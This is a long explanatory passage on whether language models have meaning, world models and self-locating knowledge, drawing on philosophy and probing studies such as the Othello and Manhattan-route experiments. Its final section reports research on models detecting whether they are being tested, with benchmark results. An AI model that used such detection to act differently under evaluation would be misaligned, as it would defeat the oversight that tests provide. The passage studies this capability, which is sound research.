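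The octopus can manage small talk. When A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went, the octopus can only reply with the sort of praise that B used to send. Then an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon from them. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, and concluded that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn meaning.

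The octopus story has proved a poor forecast of how well language models would perform. Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got useless answers, whereas current models can give sensible advice. Current models have been trained on far more than two people's correspondence, including many accounts of bear attacks. The story's conceptual claim survives, because an octopus that had read all those accounts would still never have met a bear. But the models' success shows that far more about bears can be learned from form than the story suggests.

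Another of Bender and Koller's examples is closer to the billing agent. They argued that a system trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, could not work out what a program does if it never saw one run. They conceded that much of this code comes with tests that specify the output expected from a given input. These tests give a learner partial grounding, although Bender and Koller thought its designers would have to equip it to recognise and interpret them. A coding agent gets much more grounding, because its harness runs programs and returns the results. By Bender and Koller's standard, the agent is therefore not in the octopus's position when it deals with code, though it may still be when it deals with bears.

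Piantadosi and Hill, whose work Millière and Buckner discuss, deny that meaning requires a connection with objects. They point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, although neither has an obvious object to point at. They locate meaning in a concept's relations to other concepts, which text records in abundance. This is plausible for "justice", but as a general theory it faces the parcel problem again, and it may imply that every meaning changes whenever any one concept does.

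### Borrowing reference from other speakers

Harnad and the octopus story assume that a speaker needs her own contact with things, directly or through other words. Saul Kripke's work on names in the 1970s cast doubt on this. Someone may have only one belief about Columbus, that he was the first European to reach America. Norse sailors got there earlier, so if "Columbus" referred to whoever fits the description, this person would be talking about a Norseman. But he is talking about Columbus and is mistaken about him. Kripke explained this by a causal, historical chain in which people named a baby, others picked up the name from them, and the name eventually reached the present speaker, however little he knows.

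Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) extended this to language models, as Millière and Buckner describe. The training text consists of words that people used to refer to things. If a model counts as part of those people's linguistic community, its words could refer to the same things even if it has never encountered them. The model would then be unlike Putnam's ant, because its "Churchill" comes from people who were talking about Churchill.

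Krzanowski objects that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would be just as fluent. Its output would be meaningless, so he concludes that meaningful training text does not give a model meaning either. This objection has little force against a causal-historical theory, on which meaning depends on the origin of the text. Only the real training text has a causal chain leading back to Churchill.

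A more serious difficulty is that Kripke thought a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. Someone who names a dog "Napoleon" has no such intention and is not talking about the emperor. It is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Koch replies that a model's design takes the place of an intention, since training makes the model continue existing patterns of use. Pepp drops the requirement and argues that mechanical repetition can pass on reference.

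Lederman and Mahowald suggest a more modest position, which they call "bibliotechnism". They compare language models to cultural technologies whose output inherits its meaning from the people who wrote the source text. On this view a model, like Krzanowski's copier, produces words that are about things without itself meaning anything by them. But models also appear to introduce new names, for example for the parts of a picture they have just made out of keyboard characters. These names can't inherit their reference from earlier speakers, because the parts they name didn't exist before. Lederman and Mahowald respond that a model has the intention needed to refer to something new if attributing intentions to it gives the most tractable explanation of its behaviour.

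Borrowed reference seems a good explanation of how a model's familiar words can be about things, but its requirements are so weak that a parrot raised among historians might meet the loosest version of them.

### States with the function of tracking something

Activations are not passed down from earlier speakers as words are, so what they represent, if anything, must be explained another way. Millière and Buckner describe two conditions that many theories of mental content share. An internal state must carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information in what it does.

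If an internal state is about whatever triggers it, it can never be mistaken. Suppose a state in a frog's brain usually responds to flies and occasionally to bees. The state would then be about flies-or-bees, and a frog that snaps at a bee would have represented it correctly. The usual solution is to appeal to function. Evolution preserved the state because it helped frogs catch flies, so detecting flies is its function, and a response to a bee is an error.

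Training might give functions to a network's states in a similar way. In a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Wright compared training with natural selection because both preserve connections that improve performance. Training is more efficient because an algorithm estimates which changes will help, whereas mutations are random.

Pretraining rewards a network only for predicting text. This could give an internal state the function of tracking whether a noun is plural, but it is harder to see how it could give a state the function of tracking the length of February. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2025) argue that posttraining can give states the function of tracking such facts, because people prefer accurate answers and training on their preferences selects states that help a model produce them.

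Researchers can look for the kind of error this theory predicts. Suppose a model writes "are" after a singular subject, and researchers find with a probe that its activations at that point encode a plural subject. If they change the encoding to singular and the model then writes "is", they have good evidence that a false internal representation caused the mistake. They could use the same method on a model that gives February the wrong number of days.

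Under this theory, it is hard to specify exactly what training selects for. People reward answers that seem true to them, so the function of a state could be to track the facts or to track what people believe. The same problem arose with the frog. In an agent trained to pass tests, a state that seems to track the correct renewal date may instead have the function of tracking the date the tests require. These dates differ only when the tests are wrong or leave something out, as with the customer who joined on 31 March.

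### A mind made by lightning

Function-based theories make content depend on history, and in 1987 Donald Davidson described a case that challenges this. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is nearby. By coincidence, the tree's molecules rearrange themselves into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson, who tied meaning to a person's past dealings with the world, held that Swampman can't recognise anyone, because he has never met anyone before, and that he means nothing by his words.

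On a theory like Coelho Mollo and Millière's, Swampman's brain states are not about anything at first, since neither evolution nor learning has selected them. Many people find this hard to believe, because when Swampman looks at a bus and steps out of its way, he seems to have noticed it.

The equivalent for a machine is a random number generator that happens to produce the exact weights of a trained model. Copying the weights does not count, because the copy has them as a result of the original's training. If the model has 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, the generator would have to get 112 billion bits right by chance. The two models would respond identically to every probe and intervention, but on the function-based theory, only the trained one would have states about February.

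Defenders of such theories usually accept this. They are trying to explain actual minds, and they see no reason why their explanation should fit intuitions about freak accidents. They can add that without a history, nothing makes one of Swampman's responses a mistake rather than just a different response. Critics reply that content is supposed to explain behaviour, and that an event decades ago can affect behaviour now only through what it left in the brain.

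Swampman is a problem for anyone who holds that content can come only from past selection. It is much less of a problem for the argument about language models, because they all have training histories, and Coelho Mollo and Millière need only show that such a history is enough for content. The case does mean that, on their theory, probes and interventions alone can never settle what a state is about, because researchers also need to know what the training rewarded.

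### Does a machine need a body?

Some philosophers think that no amount of training on text could be enough, because things have meaning only for a creature with a body. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, took this view in their 1988 paper *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. They start from Martin Heidegger's description of a hammer. A carpenter at work uses the hammer skilfully, usually without thinking of it as an object with a certain weight and shape. She uses it in a setting that includes nails, houses, customers and reasons for building. Dreyfus and Dreyfus call such a setting a "world" and contrast it with a "universe", which is only a set of related facts.

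Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that a neural network can't learn to generalise as people do from examples alone. It has to treat new cases of the same type in the same way, but examples never determine what counts as the same type. The sequence 2, 4, 8 can continue with 16 if each number doubles, or with 14 if the gaps grow by two. People mostly agree on which continuations are reasonable. A designer can build that preference into a network for one task, but it won't carry over to others. Dreyfus and Dreyfus concluded that a network could share the human sense of what is appropriate only if it had human needs, desires and emotions, and a humanlike body that can be injured.

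Language models are a strong counterexample to part of this. They have no bodies, yet they continue sequences, stories and arguments much as people do, across a huge range of subjects. They seem to have learned the human sense of what is appropriate from text that people wrote. Dreyfus and Dreyfus could still answer that the models only borrow this sense and will make mistakes in situations the text doesn't cover.

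Harvard researcher David Weinberger returned to Heidegger in a 2026 essay, according to *Vì sao AI thông minh nhưng có thể không có ý thức?*, a Vietnamese news summary from Kiến Thức. An empty jar can be a drinking glass or a plant pot, depending on what someone needs. Hunger sends people to look for food, and pain makes them avoid danger. A chatbot can describe hunger and pain but doesn't have them. Weinberger's conclusion is mainly about consciousness. It extends to intentionality only if what a thought is about must depend on the thinker's own needs or on having something at stake. That is doubtful, since people think about distant galaxies and prime numbers, which have nothing to do with bodily needs. Dreyfus and Dreyfus would say that astronomy makes sense only against a background of shared human concerns. But if that background can support thoughts so far from anyone's needs, it is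 less obvious that each thinker must have her own body.

Heidegger's ideas can also support the opposite view. Millerman School's *Being-in-the-World-Model* argues that language models may be closer to having a "world" than systems that learn physics, because a world in Heidegger's sense is a horizon of meaning. Text does record what people use jars for, and a system that learned only how jars fall and break would miss this.

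Cameras, tools and robot bodies give a model new connections with things. Wright argues in Nonzero that a model that takes in images "would know an apple if it met one on the street". The network receives an image as numbers, much as a person's brain receives light from an apple as nerve signals. Searle would have called the image more symbols, but its arriving as numbers can't by itself be an objection. With a camera, an apple causes the model's input directly, rather than only through people who wrote about apples. Tools and robot arms let the model's output change things, and the results can show that it was wrong.

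Millière and Buckner point out that, on the function-based theory, a system doesn't need images or a body to have states about things in the world, and having them isn't enough. A text-only model could have states about apples if training selected those states for getting facts about apples right. A robot with cameras and arms could lack such states if its training never selected for them. Cameras and arms still make it easier for training to select states that track apples themselves, since apples don't change with what people write about them.

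### What the word "file" is about

Suppose the billing repository contains two files called "renewals". One calculates the dates for real customers, and the other is an old copy in an archive folder. The agent opens the archived copy by mistake and writes in its working notes, "This file mishandles short months."

For Searle, the word "file" is about something only because an engineer could read it. Harnad's problem is less severe here than it is for "bear", since files are made of symbols and the agent can open, change and run them. On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, "file" refers to computer files because generations of programmers have used it that way. That history does not explain how "this file" could refer to a particular one of the two files, since the training text may have contained neither. For that, the agent needs an intention, or at least some simpler way of having a particular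 file in mind.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus would say that a file, like the hammer, is a piece of equipment. It has its place in a business where people pay for things and get angry when they pay twice. In their view, the agent could know every line of both files and every fact about the company and still have only a universe.

On the function-based theory, the agent may have made a genuine error. Training on coding tasks favours states that track which file a program runs. If one of these states now encodes the archived copy, it misrepresents the repository, and "this file" expresses the mistake. Researchers could test this by changing the state to encode the live file and checking whether the agent then edits that file.

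## Do trained networks contain a model of the world?

A state that tracks which file a program runs would represent one fact about the billing repository. If the agent also had states for the other files, the tests and the renewal dates, and these states changed together correctly after each edit, it would have what researchers call a world model.

Researchers use the term "world model" for several things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes video generators and learned simulators among the systems that go by the name. A survey, *World Models* (2026), gives the usual definition in AI as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how the changes depend on an agent's actions. Here, a world model is an internal structure that mirrors the states of some domain and how they change. The system must also use that structure, because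 its use matters to the question of knowledge.

Saying that a network has a coherent world model involves three claims: that information about the domain can be read from the network, that the network uses this information, and that the information consistently describes one possible world. Each claim needs separate evidence. A billing agent's activations might encode the length of February without any later step depending on it. Or the agent might use that length to calculate dates, but count February as 28 days when going forwards and 30 when going backwards.

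### A definition exact enough to test

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines a world model precisely enough for experiments. In one example, a neural network steers a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera turns the state of the real room, w, into an image, α(w). The network's early layers turn the image into activations, f₁(α(w)), and its later layers turn those into motor commands.

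Does the network contain a model of the robot's position? A person could look at the room and mark the position on a floor plan, which gives φ(w). A probe, g, could try to read the same position from the activations. The network contains the model if, to a good approximation,

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

for every state of the room. Both g and φ have to be simple. Otherwise the probe could work out the position for itself from whatever the activations preserve of the image.

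Some world models that meet this definition are trivial, so Li and colleagues add further conditions. A model is "learned" only if an equally simple probe can't read it from the input. For example, researchers have read the locations of places from language models' activations, but statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough map, so the network may have done little to produce it. A model is "emergent" if a simple probe also can't read it from the output, and "causal" if changing it changes the output accordingly.

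The definition does not depend on performance. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences, but Li and colleagues see no point in saying that it has a model of the game. The definition also covers only states, not how actions change them.

### Reading a board from a list of moves

Three years earlier, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for a world model in a network that continued games of Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves shows where each disc was placed but not its current colour.

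The researchers trained a small language model solely to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board, and nothing in the tokens indicated which squares were neighbours. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

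To test whether the network had memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained the network again. The network still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on games it could not have memorised.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, was wrong about more than 20% of squares. A slightly more powerful probe was wrong about only 1.7% at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about roughly 26% when applied to an untrained network, so the drop in error came from what the network had learned.

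The probe could read the board from the network's activations, but the network might not have been using that information. To test this, the researchers chose a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations until the probe read the disc as black. They let the network finish its calculation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, it averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. If the predictions had stayed as they were before the change, the average would have been 2.68. The intervention worked just as well when no legal game could reach the altered board, so the network can't have been recalling a similar game.

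Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to read the board. The network encodes discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is. The pattern that stands for black on one turn therefore stands for white on the next, which is why a linear probe trained on colours did badly. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was up to 99.6% accurate. Adding the "mine" direction to the activations was enough to flip a disc in the network's representation of the board and change the predicted moves to match. These results are stronger evidence than the original probe's, because a linear probe can compute very little itself.

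The network seems to use both its representation of the board and some shortcuts, much as language models mix good and crude methods of arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often arrived at the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Most squares are full by then, and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move, so a cruder rule may be enough. But even late in the game, changing the network's representation of the board changed its moves.

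### Two routes to the same corner

Neither experiment was designed to test whether everything such a network represents is consistent. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues devised a test for this that needs only the network's output. It relies on the fact that if two histories lead to the same state, the same things can happen next.

In a town with four corners around a single block, a driver can get from the south-west corner to the north-east corner by going east and then north, or north and then east. The only ways out of the north-east corner are west and south. If a network trained on lists of directions allows "west" after "east, north" but not after "north, east", no map of the town could fit its answers. Each answer may come from a route in its training data, but the network has failed to treat the two routes as leading to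 one place. Vafa and colleagues call this a failure of compression. A failure of distinction is the opposite mistake, in which the network treats different places as the same.

A test that checks only whether the next move is legal can miss both failures. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which players continue until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions. To tell a column with two spaces left from one with three, a test has to check whether three more discs can be dropped into it.

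They applied the test to networks that had learned to give directions between intersections in Manhattan, using pickup and drop-off points from real taxi rides. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes shortest under varying traffic, and a third from random routes. All three did very well by ordinary measures. Almost every turn they proposed was legal, and a probe could read the current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route in 97% of new cases.

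That network scored only 0.10 out of 1 on compression, and the one trained on varying traffic scored 0.05. The network trained on random wanderings scored 0.50 and was almost perfect at distinction. Vafa and colleagues then drew the street map implied by this network's routes. Their method kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route left no alternative. This map had some streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. Occasional errors in otherwise correct directions would not explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

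They also tested the networks with detours, replacing some of a network's turns with other legal ones. The network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99% of the time without detours, 69% with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, and 8% with a 10% chance. Judging by the size of its training data, a route had about 38 turns, so at the 1% rate about 68% of routes would have had no detour. This is very close to the 69% that stayed valid, which suggests that a single detour usually ruined the route.

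The network trained on random wanderings, by contrast, still gave valid routes 97% of the time when the researchers replaced half its turns, so an impossible map does not always make a network fragile. The map may also look worse than it is. The test counted a turn as allowed if the network gave it a probability above 1%, so a small difference near that cut-off could register as a contradiction. The researchers tried other cut-offs, but a later paper, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), describes such thresholds as sensitive and proposes a method without them. It also warns that probes can make a world model look sounder than it is.

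Vafa and colleagues gave the same test to two of the original Othello networks. The one trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction, and played almost perfectly after detours. The other, trained on about 110,000 championship games, failed to group together most pairs of openings that led to the same board. Random data seems to have helped in both Manhattan and Othello, though the random sets were also far larger. Random data is much more varied than expert data, and a network trained only on sensible routes gets no examples of recovering from a bad one.

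Eight large language models, all now long out of date, had similar trouble with a puzzle about seating three people. "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" implies the same arrangement as "Ann is in seat 1 and Carl is in seat 3", so a model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, which tests for this, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53.

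### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

A network could also have a good model of its world for one task and fail to use it for another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, with the history of astronomy in mind. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' paths very accurately from geometrical patterns, and Isaac Newton later explained those paths with laws that also applied to many other problems.

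The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving round a sun and trained a network to predict each next position. It did so almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. They then trained it further on some examples of the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already represented the planets in Newton's terms should have needed few examples. Its force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to summarise the predictions, and it found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Three of the five left out distance altogether. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a comparison system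 that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

That comparison favored the other system, because a planet's own mass has little effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so positions alone give a network little information about one of the quantities in the law. The strange formulas also only summarize bad predictions and may not correspond to anything in the network. But the network did not reliably use even distance, which is easy to calculate from the positions. The study is good evidence that near-perfect prediction of orbits doesn't require Newton's law.

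Vafa and colleagues similarly concluded that new Othello networks recover "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network on a few labelled games and checked whether it gave the same label to different move lists that led to the same board. For the type of network that language models use, training it first to predict Othello moves made almost no difference: it scored 0.70 with that training and 0.71 without it, where 1 is perfect. When they trained another network to draw the board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

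This is compatible with the earlier Othello results. A network can represent the board and use that representation to choose moves without using it to learn something else. The network was first trained only to predict moves, so two boards that allow the same moves were equivalent for that purpose.

### What a competent agent must contain

Most of these failures came from networks with a narrow skill. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate model of its environment.

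Their theorem describes the environment by its transition probabilities. P is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The proof assumes that:

- there are finitely many states and at least two actions;
- the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the probabilities never change;
- the agent observes the whole state and does not choose at random.

A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

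|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth for an agent that can handle 101 sub-goals, and within 0.007 for one that can handle 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it achieves long enough goals at a decent rate.

The proof relies on bets that the agent must choose between. Suppose a payment service answers 70% of requests, and an agent must first press one of two buttons. With A, it succeeds if at most r of its next ten requests get an answer, and with B, it succeeds if more than r do. When r is 6, B is the better choice, with a 65% chance of success, but when r is 7, A is better, with 62%. An observer who knows nothing about the service can raise r one step at a time and see the agent switch from B to A at 7. If the agent always chooses the better bet, this switch means that the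 service answers between about 65% and 74% of requests. The range is narrower with more requests and wider if the agent sometimes chooses badly.

The argument applies only to agents whose goals take several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain a model of the world, because it has to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely that action is to work.

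A version of the procedure was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The procedure still recovered the environment with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem doesn't show how the agent works inside or that it uses the model, for example to plan, and Richens and colleagues explicitly decline to draw conclusions about what the agent knows. The theorem's conditions would be satisfied by a gigantic table that listed a good action for every goal and every history, much like Ned Block's conversation machine. An observer could extract an accurate model from the table's answers, although the table contains nothing like a board or a map. The theorem therefore shows that information about the world can be recovered from an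 agent's choices, whereas a probe recovers it from activations.

The theorem assumes that the agent observes everything, so it doesn't cover the billing agent, which reads one file at a time and never sees the customers. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random, as language models usually do. Cifuentes also shows that the theorem holds with far fewer goals. Choosing at random makes the recovered model less accurate, but it doesn't let an agent avoid learning about its environment.

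*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a language model trained to simulate agents' software environments, cites the theorem to argue that general agents need world models. The theorem is a reasonable motive for building such a simulator, but it isn't evidence that today's coding agents contain world models, because nobody has shown that those agents are competent at the range of goals the theorem requires. The taxi network that failed after one detour isn't a counterexample to the theorem, since it was good at only one sort of goal.

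### Does a patchy model count as knowledge?

Li and colleagues speculate that a "local" world model, one that works only for some states of the world, may be the most that anyone can find in a general-purpose system. The grid-puzzle results of Beger and colleagues suggest that newer systems also have patchy world models. But those results are weaker evidence of an incoherent world model than the Manhattan map, because they are largely due to simple unreliability.

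A street map of Manhattan that no real city could match does not show that a network knows nothing about Manhattan. A commuter can know the way from the station to the office, including where to turn, even if her beliefs about how the surrounding streets connect are wrong and contradict each other.

A network's claim to know a fact is weaker if it contradicts itself in closely related cases. Suppose a network correctly allows a left turn at a corner after one familiar route but rules it out after another route. Its answer depends on the route, which is irrelevant to whether the street is there, so at most it knows that the turn is possible after the familiar route. The Othello network trained on random games has a better claim to know the board, because its predictions stay correct across different move orders and after unfamiliar moves, and because changing its internal representation of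 the board changes the moves it predicts. It is more reasonable to ask what a network knows about each part of its world, and under what conditions, than to ask whether it has "a world model".

Richens and colleagues discuss the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that a machine may not need an internal model because the world is its own best model. A coding agent can often work this way, reopening a file it has lost track of or running a test whose result it can't predict. A patchy model does less harm to such an agent than to a taxi network that must give directions without checking the streets.

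An engineer can test the billing agent's model by taking away this help. She could have the agent produce the same files through two different series of edits, stop it from reopening them or running the tests, and ask which tests will pass. If its answers consistently depend on which series of edits it made, the agent has a record of what it did but no coherent model of the resulting program. The agent needs such a model most when checking is impossible or impractical, such as when it must predict what the program will charge customers on the last day of February.

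## Can a language model tell what it is and what situation it is in?

Even an agent with a perfect model of the billing program may not know whether it is working on the live copy or a researcher's test copy. It would then lack self-locating knowledge, which is knowledge of which thing in the world one is, where one is, and what time it is.

The philosopher John Perry gave the best-known example in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). He once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap, until Perry realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack in his own trolley only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

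Perry argued that no description can replace the word "I" in this explanation. The belief that "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which uses "I" again. The word "now" works the same way. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon can sit in his office at noon until he realises that it starts now.

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggested that they might see every part of their world equally well and so be unable to identify their own viewpoints. Since they already know every fact about the world, the knowledge they lack must be of another kind. Lewis proposed that all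 belief consists of ascribing properties to oneself. Someone who believes that a glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to herself the property of living in a world where it does. The gods correctly ascribe to themselves every property of that sort, but neither can ascribe to himself the property of living on the tallest mountain, a property only one of them has.

Some philosophers deny that "I" raises any special problem. Someone can believe that the evening star is bright without believing that the morning star is, although both are Venus. On this view, Perry's ignorance was of the same ordinary kind. Perry (2022) still maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that some indexicals are essential. On either view, he lacked information he needed before he could clean up the sugar.

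### What reading about language models leaves out

Lewis also discussed Perry's character Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads his own biography and a detailed account of the library, and still doesn't know who or where he is. A language model is in a similar position, since its training text describes language models, the companies that make them and the tests that researchers give them. The model is worse off than Lingens in one respect, because most of this text was written before the model existed and describes its predecessors.

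Lingens can escape because he can see the shelves around him as well as read the books. If he works out that exactly one person is seeing those shelves, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens in aisle five, he knows who and where he is. A model can use its current input in the same way. Suppose the billing agent has learned from its training text that coding agents receive instructions, a list of tools and the contents of files, and its current input has that form. It can then infer that it is probably a language model working as a coding agent. It needs further clues to find out the date, because people may use the same weights for years after training.

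A model can produce the sentence "I am a language model" without inferring that it is one, because posttraining can teach it the words. Pretraining alone seems to teach them poorly. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) examined continuations written by models that had received no posttraining. About 29% mentioned an AI in the third person, as in "the chatbot replied". But of 42,500 continuations from the small model Pythia-410M, only 62 contained an AI describing itself in the first person. Across all the models tested, 74% of such self-descriptions came when the prompt began a story about a chatbot, and writing "I" for a character doesn't show that a model has identified itself. Newer models may differ, because they learn from text that contains far more chatbot output.

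Perry's realisation changed what he did. Such a change in behaviour is a better test of self-locating knowledge than what a model says about itself. A model that knows what it is should use that information even when nobody asks for it.

### What "I" refers to

*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) lists several things that a model's "I" might refer to. It could be the underlying model, an abstract object made up of the network's design and its weights. It could be the running process that produced the word, but one process may handle conversations with many users at once, so it is unclear whether "I" covers all of those conversations or only the current one. Or it could be the model together with the saved state of a single conversation.

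David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours something close to the last of these. He argues that users talk to a thread, a virtual entity tied to one conversation's memory. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post, illustrates the idea with an online shopping cart. Several computers around the world may hold parts of the cart, but the customer still has one cart that keeps its contents from page to page. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the question of where the interlocutor physically is reasonably interesting but a dead end.

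Others think that users talk to a character that the model plays. Keeling and Street defend the view that such characters have minds, according to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026). One argument for this view is that people predict a conversation best by attributing beliefs and wishes to the character. *We Built a Mirror* is sceptical of it. The paper accepts that "I" may refer to a model, a service, a character or a session, but denies that this is any reason to think a conscious subject lies behind the word.

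What "I" refers to depends on what the model is saying. If the billing agent writes "I learned Python from public code", this is true of the weights. "I changed line 40" is true of the thread, but false of every other thread that runs on the same weights. The thread seems the best candidate for questions about the agent's situation. The same weights may be serving a researcher's test and a paying customer at the same time, so they are not in any single situation. Each thread is in only one, and it contains all the evidence about which one.

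A thread also mixes text from several sources, so a model needs to tell its own contributions from other people's. Chat software labels each message as coming from the model, the user or the operator who set up the conversation. To test whether models can tell these sources apart, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put the same text under each label and compared the resulting activations. In 13 of 25 models, the activations for text labelled as the model's own were distinct from those for the other two labels. Seven models could say which messages were theirs, and all seven were among those 13. For example, the probability that Qwen3.8-27B said it had written a message was 0.77 when the message carried its own label and at most 0.07 otherwise.

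The researchers then replaced the mark's values with those from the same text presented as a user's message. In all seven configurations they edited, the models largely stopped claiming the message as their own. They also devised a number-guessing game in which a message announces that its writer has chosen the secret number. Without being asked who wrote the message, the model should wait for a guess if the message is its own and make a guess if it is the user's. Editing the mark changed which role the models took, much as Perry's change of belief changed what he did about the sack. However, the mark tracks how a message is labeled rather than who actually wrote it, so a model with this ability would claim a stranger's words if someone labeled them as the model's.

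### Telling a test from ordinary use

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its current circumstances, and its use of that knowledge. In 2024 Laine, Chughtai and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which divided situational awareness into seven components and tested each with questions. One set of questions gave a model a short text and asked whether the text came from a test or from deployment, meaning ordinary use after release. The models of the time scored above chance, but on some tasks even the best scored far below people. Chat assistants scored higher than the base models developers had trained them from, although they did no better on general knowledge.

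Later work has focused on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, or its tendency to say so. In 2025, Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine models which ones came from tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools.

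AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model gives three tests scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two real conversations 0.6 and 0.2. The test scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Adding 0.1 to every score wouldn't change the AUROC, which is useful here because a question that mentions tests may make a model suspect one everywhere. But this also means a model can have a perfect AUROC and still call every real conversation a test.

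EvalDetectBench updated this work using twelve newer models as judges, with 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. For each transcript, a judge answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. The researchers chose the questions separately for each judge, because the same question could work well for one model and badly for another. The judges' AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

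The judges' scores partly reflected features unrelated to testing. Six models judged whether real coding sessions, produced by the same six models, looked like tests or real use. Because every session was real, the model that produced it should have made no difference to the scores, but it explained 11.25% of their variation. All six judges, including those from rival companies, thought Claude Opus 4.5's sessions looked the most like real use. Further analysis traced the effect mainly to the models' writing styles.

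A judge's answer could also depend on how the researchers asked. On two sets of tests that resemble real work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive for the exchange, but usually did when asked about its origin. These answers may be less contradictory than they look, because a benchmark can contain a task that somebody once needed done.

### Tests that look like real use

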